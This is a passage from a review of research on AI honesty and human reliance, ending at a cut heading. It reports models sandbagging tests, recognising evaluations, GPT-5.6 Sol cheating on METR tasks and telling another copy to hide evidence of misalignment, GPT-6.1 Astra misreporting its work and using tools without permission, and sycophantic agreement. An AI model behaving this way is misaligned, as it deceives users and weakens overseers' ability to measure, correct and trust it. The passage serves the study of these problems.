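A model that is honest only when it expects someone to grade its honesty could do well on MASK and still mislead its users. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered several questions about where each one came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, here the chance that a test gets a higher score than a real exchange, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, each developer's newest did better than its older ones.

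These scores measure what models can do when asked. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this with an image classifier, which can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. The scores also depend on how the questions are selected. Using a fixed set lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions for each model.

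Models sometimes mention in their reasoning traces, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. That rise could mean that the model recognised more tests or that it mentioned them more often. Li and colleagues also cite research on o3 in which training aimed only at capabilities led to reasoning about the test or its grading, known as metagaming.

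A model's written replies are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six publicly available models, comparing an internal signal of being tested with what each model wrote about being tested. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19 in either direction. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK prompts gave no sign of awareness, although every model had an internal signal that separated tests from real use better than chance. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

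It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering models' internal awareness of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed written statements of awareness in reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. These findings are compatible, since a model may still recognise a test after "this looks like a test" is deleted from its trace. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between observed and unobserved conditions.

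On this evidence, many models can recognise tests, but fewer clearly act on it. Test results can then be too favourable or too unfavourable, since a model may behave well because it expects a grade, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no real consequences. More tests of the same kind do not correct this error, as with the track record in the theory section.

### Deliberate underperformance

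Models can also understate what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers test for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a deliberately low score could lead them to release it with too few safeguards. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that getting more than half of the answers right would prevent its deployment. The model did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its trace that it needed to underperform. This behavior meets all three conditions for strategic deception, though the scenario was staged.

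Sometimes a score alone reveals the deception. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\times 0.25\times 0.75}\approx 4.3$$

Someone who guesses on a test of 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right on average. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that, so a person who scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Clinicians use this principle to detect patients who feign impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always chooses the second option will get about 25 right if the correct answers are evenly spread, the same as a model that guesses.

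Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts can detect underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team had 160 working hours to identify those two from the models' answers and internal states. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging the three others. After 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

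Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities hidden through deliberate training may be easier to recover than those a model hides without such training. Their final game involved only five models, all built by one team, so it does not provide a general detection rate.

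### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and got estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20. METR measures ability by the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

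| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol solved a task within the rules, so it may understate what the model could do if it did not cheat. Counting it as success measures how often Sol got the result by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It inferred from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

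Any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success, which would make even the 11.3-hour figure too high as a measure of legitimate work. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software, though METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate.

METR also reports that, in incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that such overt behaviour came to light, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But it said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous without separate evidence that detection still works. METR's independence was limited because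 OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because the model misreported its own work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used external tools and services without asking permission.

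Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing them. An agent that persists through obstacles has more opportunities to exceed its instructions, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within instructions.

These accounts call the behaviour deceptive but give no rates and do not describe the tests. They therefore do not show whether the model internally represented its actions correctly when it misreported them, or lost track of a long task. Either fault can mislead a user who relies on the model's report instead of inspecting the work.

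Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour. That training carries the risk METR described, because a reward based on detected misreports may also favour misreports that nobody detects. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's training of its most advanced models was still paused at the time because of a separate incident, and that the company had installed monitoring meant to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. OpenAI has since issued a system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

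### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in July 2025 that researchers studying AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, were repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Researchers then believed that chimpanzees and gorillas were learning to use sign language. One of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation.

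One example they give is the well-known story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to them to get past a test meant to block bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and the full transcript is not public. They also criticise a widely cited experiment on sandbagging because researchers told the model to underperform, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Other experiments use elaborate stories that leave a model few ways to reach its goal except an unethical one. A model that wavers between two conflicting instructions sounds dangerous if one of them is to shut itself down, but would not if both were about which dessert to recommend.

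They also object to words such as "pretending" for a system that can play many roles and may have no identity behind them. In their view, a system deceives only if it privately maintains an accurate representation while misleading someone, and researchers who cannot show this should be cautious about using the word "deception".

Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that one example is enough to reveal a serious risk. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern can show which. To the objection that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence, they reply that interpreting evidence according to the stakes leads to groupthink, though they accept that rapid progress sometimes justifies publishing early results.

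A further reply is that a capacity to deceive is dangerous even without a tendency to do so. They accept this but consider the risk smaller, because a compliant model will do as it is told. This is less reassuring for users than for developers, because a company could instruct a compliant model to mislead its customers, who cannot override the instruction. MASK's scenarios with private instructions test this case, so they remain relevant to users' trust even if they provide little evidence about spontaneous scheming.

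The critique does not apply equally to all the evidence. MASK checks whether a model holds a belief that contradicts its statement, and the experiment with opposite beliefs about the grader has a control condition. METR's measurement came after the critique and used ordinary coding tasks whose rules Sol broke, so following instructions does not explain its cheating. The public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is more vulnerable to the critique because it is a company's summary of unpublished tests. None of this work measures how often models deliberately deceive people in everyday use.

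### Training models to confess

In 2025, OpenAI researchers took a more direct approach and trained a version of GPT-5 to report its own misconduct. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for turning itself in and lets it keep whatever it gained from the misconduct (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because the model loses nothing by admitting a fault, the method is meant to remove the incentive that makes cheap talk uninformative.

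Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used situations designed to provoke misconduct, such as questions about obscure facts and impossible problems that invite cheating. The trained model confessed much more often than the ordinary one. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives figures for a test of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. If they are shares of all answers, the last cell follows by subtraction:

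| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 46.9% |

The model hallucinated in about 42% of its answers and confessed to 93% of those. Only 6% of the answers without a confession contained a hallucination, so the confessions were highly informative. But about a fifth of the sound answers also came with a confession, and a user who rejected every answer with a confession would lose those sound answers. These rates come from questions chosen to cause hallucinations and may not hold for ordinary ones.

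*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* points out that a model cannot confess to something it does not recognise as wrong. Confessions are therefore better suited to misconduct the model recognises than to confident errors. Training a model against the misconduct it confesses could also make its confessions less reliable. The Center for AI Safety warns that such training would favour both models that behave well and models that misbehave and hide it. To avoid teaching dishonesty, the researchers trained confessions on different examples from those they used to improve capabilities.

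There is some evidence that honesty about small faults extends to larger ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. It warns that training the same model to do its task and to confess could in theory harm its performance, and proposes a separate component for honest reporting that is switched off while the model does its task.

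A detailed confession can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models with and without implanted faults. Confession rates varied greatly with the fault and the question. One model with no implanted fault produced a specific, alarming confession whose details depended largely on the wording of the question.

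## Experiments with people: reading confidence statements and explanations

The usefulness of a self-report depends on how people respond to it. To study this, experimenters show participants a mix of right and wrong answers from an AI system, give different groups different confidence statements or explanations, and record which answers each group accepts. Because the experimenters know which answers are right, they can measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. They usually write or alter the self-reports themselves, so the results show how people respond to a kind of report but are little evidence of how often real systems produce it.

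### Confidence as a number

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from an AI system that attached a confidence score to each recommendation. Accuracy improved by 20% with well-calibrated scores (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%) but by only 2% with miscalibrated ones (0% to 4%). Participants tended to accept confident recommendations even when the advice was wrong, and low miscalibrated scores led them to reject correct advice. They also found the system more useful when its confidence scores were high.

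Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a milder distortion in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each of ten practice photographs and 30 more, they made a first choice, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, 70% of which were right. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

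The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the calibrated group, which saw 70% confidence, but by only 7.2 points in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident one. So an error of ten points in average confidence removed about two-fifths of the benefit. Only 26% of the overconfident group correctly described the AI's confidence as too high, and only 29% of the underconfident group described it as too low. Neither group's trust ratings differed significantly from those of the calibrated group.

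The loss was much larger in Fregosi and colleagues' study, possibly because the miscalibration there went beyond shifting every score up or down by a fixed amount. If wrong answers get high scores and right ones get low scores, a person who follows the scores will do worse than one who ignores them.

### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

In theory, a user can correct a known, fixed bias by subtracting it. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment, with another 126 people, that comes close to testing this. Before the practice photographs, participants learned from a message whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each practice task they found out whether their final choice was right, and at the end of practice they found out how accurate they and the AI had been.

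| Average stated confidence | Told about it? | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Here, misuse means over-reliance and disuse means under-reliance. The reported rates cannot be the shares of all wrong advice that people adopted and all right advice that they rejected, because the calibrated group adopted 57% of advice in the first experiment, far more than those shares would allow. Only the differences between groups are therefore informative.

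About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and the small improvement in their accuracy could be due to chance. Those with the underconfident AI showed no significant changes in behaviour, even though the message had told them that the AI was better than it claimed.

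Trust ratings suggest why. In the overconfident group, trust in the AI's confidence fell, and trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the rating scale, although the predictions were just as accurate as before. Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions also fell. People seem to have taken the faulty confidence scores as a sign that the predictions were worse too.

This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it looks. The message accompanied feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and the comparison is between two experiments that recruited separately. The message to the overconfident group also used the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. Anyone who took the example literally would have subtracted too much from the AI's stated confidence. Ten practice tasks are too few to correct that impression,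 since an accuracy of 70% measured over ten tasks has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A message giving the actual size of the bias might work better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

### Confidence in words

Chatbots express doubt in words more often than in numbers. In a study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, summarised by their university (UC Irvine, 2025), 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answers to exam-style questions were to be right. They consistently overestimated the accuracy of the model's ordinary answers, and the accompanying explanations did not help them judge which were right.

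Steyvers and colleagues then added "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to the answers, depending on the model's internal confidence. People's confidence followed the wording, and they became better at estimating the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. But longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A model can lengthen any answer, so length works like a message in cheap talk.

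In that study, the wording depended on the model's internal confidence. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead added hedges at random. It gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw a fictional search engine's answers with linked sources, based on real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers contained a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

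The table gives estimates of how often people gave the same answer as the AI. For the group without AI, the figures show how often they reached that answer on their own.

| Group and type of answer | Same answer when the AI was right | Same answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
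| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| General group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Overall, first-person hedging raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The general wording raised it to 67.9%, which could be chance. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, but the AI in this experiment was wrong half the time. The separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the overall result.

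Hedging reduced agreement more when the AI was wrong, even though the hedges were random and so gave no information about whether an answer was right. This is probably because hedging prompted people to check. If they had only discounted hedged answers, they would have rejected right and wrong ones to the same degree. In the first-person group, the share of answers that people based partly on their own internet search rose from 23% to 34% when the AI hedged, and the share they based on the AI's answer fell from 73% to 57%. In the general group, people spent about 2.2 minutes on a question with a hedged answer and 1.8 on one with a plain answer. If hedging does work by prompting checks, it will help people less when they have no means of checking.

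First-person hedging also made people less willing to use the system, with ratings falling from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant complained that its answers were "very non-committal". Fregosi and colleagues found that people rate confident systems as more useful. Together, these findings suggest that a developer could lose users by making a system hedge, even if the hedging would help those users make better decisions.

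When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said that it could not answer the question, but a few suggested that it was trying to seem more human, protect its credibility or avoid liability. If such suspicions became common, even well-calibrated hedges would have less effect.

### Finding errors in an explanation

An explanation can in principle expose a wrong answer, because it gives readers something to examine. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice errors in step-by-step reasoning. For each of 400 moral scenarios, consisting of an image and a short text, they had GPT-4V write a chain of reasoning about whether the conduct was acceptable. They left some chains intact and introduced one error into each of the others. The error was an omission of an important premise or step, a contradiction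 between parts of the chain, or a hallucinated detail that was not in the scenario.

Each of 800 participants read one chain and its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Chain of reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
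| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row gives the rate of false alarms. People were about 4.5 times as likely to report an error in a chain with a contradiction as in a sound one, but only 2.5 times as likely in a chain with an omission. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. They face the same difficulty with an unfaithful reasoning trace that leaves out the hint behind its answer.

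Readers may have missed some omissions because they thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, not because they were inattentive. But the study may overstate how much people notice in ordinary use, because Park and colleagues asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. That question prompts people to look for one, and nobody asks it of ordinary users.

People who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for sound reasoning. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the participant missed it and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other errors. These comparisons are correlations. Missing an error may lead people to agree with the verdict, but people who already agree with it may also read less critically.

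Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in a confident one. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone made no significant difference to ratings of agreement or trust, so a survey that measured only those ratings would have missed the effect on error reporting.

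It is less clear that confident readers became worse at spotting errors. The three figures for tone average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of chain in the table and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. The tone figures therefore seem to include sound chains, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that readers also missed more real errors.

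A second model can help check the reasoning, but models also have trouble detecting omissions. Six models detected 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a comparison of three prompts, the detection rate for omissions was 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error and 90% with one that asked specifically about omissions. The omission-specific prompt also raised the false alarm rate on sound chains of reasoning from 20% to 50%.

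### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Someone can misjudge an explanation and still make the right decision about the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured those decisions in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and four of the eight were right. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

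There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model
- an argument for the answer, which a third model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, also by the third model

False trust, the measure in the paper's title, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

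| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

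The results do not support the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates, a simple measure of discrimination, was 6 points with no explanation and 21 with either traces or two-sided arguments. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation, although the paper states that traces and one-sided arguments increased it.

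The claim about persuasion fits the one-sided arguments somewhat better. They raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The model was told to defend the answer whether or not it was correct, so the existence of an argument was no evidence for the answer. Even so, in 83% of cases participants found these arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual traces. A different model had produced the answer, so the arguments could not have been accounts of how it was reached.

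People accepted 87% of answers whose traces they rated helpful and 36% of the others, but their judgements were correct more often for the others (67% versus 56%). The feeling of having understood a trace was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The helpfulness ratings may also partly result from the decision to accept or reject, since people gave them after judging the answer.

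### What 25 people per group can show

Each group in this study gave about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so most of the differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for acceptance of wrong answers is 44% to 64% with no explanation and 37% to 57% with two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems, and in that model the reduction in wrong acceptances from two-sided arguments compared with no explanation could easily be due to chance ($p=0.16$).

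Two other differences were significant at the usual 5% level. With two-sided arguments, people made more correct judgements than with no explanation ($p=0.03$) and accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided arguments ($p=0.02$). But these are two of 12 comparisons of people's judgements, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

A rough calculation gives the size of study needed. If the true rates are $p_1=0.542$ and $p_2=0.469$, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group must judge about

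$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 730$$

wrong answers. At four per person, that is more than 180 people per group. The true number would probably be higher, because several judgements by one person tell less than the same number by different people.

The increase in right acceptances from traces is larger, but a similar calculation gives an interval from about 2 to 28 points. The study therefore gives some reason to think that explanations help people who cannot solve a problem, and to test two-sided arguments on a larger scale, but its results are not enough to rank the four kinds of explanation.

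How well two-sided arguments work probably also depends on what the argument against the answer contains. In the paper's example, the AI solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution. A reader who cannot do the integral cannot tell such a warning from a real objection. Over many problems, such warnings would make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

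### Less reliance or better reliance

Bo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, tested several interventions on people receiving advice from language models. The interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when an intervention makes people accept less advice overall, including correct advice.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. Suppose an intervention lowers acceptance of wrong answers by $w$ percentage points and acceptance of right answers by $r$. If a share $p$ of the system's answers are right, the number of correct decisions per 100 answers changes by

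$$(1-p)\,w-p\,r$$

This is positive only if $p<w/(w+r)$. The table applies the formula to two of the studies above.

| Change | Fewer right answers accepted | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Helps if the system is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge instead of plain answer (Kim and colleagues) | 3.0 points | 8.4 points | 74% of the time |
| General hedge instead of plain answer (Kim and colleagues) | 11.7 points | 15.2 points | 57% of the time |
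| Two-sided instead of one-sided argument (Palod and colleagues) | 6.3 points | 11.1 points | 64% of the time |
| Two-sided argument instead of trace (Palod and colleagues) | 7.3 points | 7.1 points | 49% of the time |

In both studies the AI was right half the time, which makes any reduction in reliance look good. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were right 79% of the time on average. At that accuracy, each of these changes would cause more wrong answers than it prevented, if people responded the same way.

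The thresholds are rough, because the estimates behind them are imprecise and people may respond differently to a more accurate system. They are also calculated as if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine, the threshold for general hedges rises from 57% to 87%. Kim and colleagues' hedges were also random. If hedges appeared mostly on wrong answers, people would reject fewer right ones, so better calibration makes hedging useful for more accurate systems.

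### Sources and friction

Sources let a reader check an answer against something the model did not write. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues that used general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones, as did inconsistencies in the explanation.

Readers have to open the sources to benefit fully from them, but a list of sources can reassure people who have not read them. In the 2024 medical experiment, every AI answer came with links, and people still agreed with 67% of the wrong unhedged answers. They clicked a link for only about a third of the answers, but said they had based their decision on reading the sources for about two-thirds. One participant said they had assumed the AI was right if the title of a link gave the same answer.

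Other interventions add friction, meaning extra effort or delay before a user accepts an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reported that "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps that require users to think first, can reduce over-reliance. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which seeing the range of likely house prices made people slow down and think more analytically about an AI's valuation. The extra time helps only if people can use it to check the answer, as Kim and colleagues' participants could by searching the internet.

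The opposite approach is to make the material easier to read. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned long reasoning traces into interactive diagrams with summaries, and 18 participants understood the model's reasoning better and with less effort than from the raw text. Better understanding might help people find errors, but it might also make them more trusting, as with the traces that Palod and colleagues' participants found helpful. *ReTrace* measured comprehension, effort and confidence, so it cannot show which effect occurred.

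### When people answer first

One common form of friction is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, which used a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, a human team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

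People and AI did better together than either did alone. Under-reliance was the more common mistake, unlike in the medical experiment. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Under-reliance was worst when one of the AI teammates agreed with the team's wrong first answer. Teams then failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, and the most skilled teams did this especially often. Answering first may make people hold on to their own mistakes. But Gor and colleagues had no group that answered second, and the players were experts, so the order may not be the cause.

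Stated confidence is useful mainly when the person and the AI disagree, because it rarely changes the decision when they agree. In disagreements, however, choosing whichever answer the AI's confidence favoured did little better than chance. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, when the answer was Christ. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which Palod and colleagues cite, confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

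Some explanations did help. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, which they could check against their own knowledge. The agents wrote their own explanations, so better agents may simply have cited more clues. Gor and colleagues also found that the features that made teams trust an explanation, such as quotations and surface similarity to the question, differed from those that predicted a right answer, such as coherent reasoning.

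## Experiments with people: assistants that agree and flatter

A sycophantic assistant's answers depend on what the user believes, unlike the confidence scores and explanations in the previous section's experiments. As the theory section showed, a user who treats the assistant's agreement as independent support will become too certain.

### Measuring sycophancy in models

On questions with known answers, researchers compare a model's errors with and without a wrong belief in the prompt. For example, they might ask for the capital of France and add "I think the answer is London". Sycophancy is the difference between two error rates:

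$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{user states a wrong belief})-P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{user states no belief})$$

The subtraction removes questions that the model gets wrong anyway. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use a stricter filter, keeping only questions that the model answers correctly when the user states no belief. They also found that agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise correspond to different directions in a model's internal states. Strengthening or weakening one barely affected the others, so training a model to stop flattering users may not stop it from agreeing with their mistakes.

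*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on 200 diagnostic cases. They got between 53.5% and 65% right with a neutral prompt. A misleading cue lowered their accuracy by 8 to 14.5 percentage points, and an authoritative cue lowered it by 19 to 32.5 points.

Personal advice has no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore measured how often models approve of what the user did:

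$$\text{action endorsement rate}=\frac{\text{replies that affirm the action}}{\text{replies that affirm it}+\text{replies that do not}}$$

The researchers tested 11 models on three collections of text. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

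Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase on zero is undefined. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict. The rate also leaves out replies that took no explicit position, which were most of the replies to the advice requests. Still, according to *When the market asks no price*, a related benchmark found that models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases, which suggests that their approval often depends on who is asking.

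Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for later models.

### Why training produces it

*AI Deception* (2023) describes a test in which Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a user's biography and then asked a political question. The models tended to give the opinion one would expect from someone with that background, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

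Sycophancy is usually explained by training on human raters' preferences, which may also encourage overconfidence. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants on open-ended writing tasks and examined the role of human feedback. According to Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), they found that people's judgements often favour sycophantic answers. If raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong, a model can score well by agreeing. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* adds that assuming the user is right can make a model seem more helpful.

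### Training models to be warm

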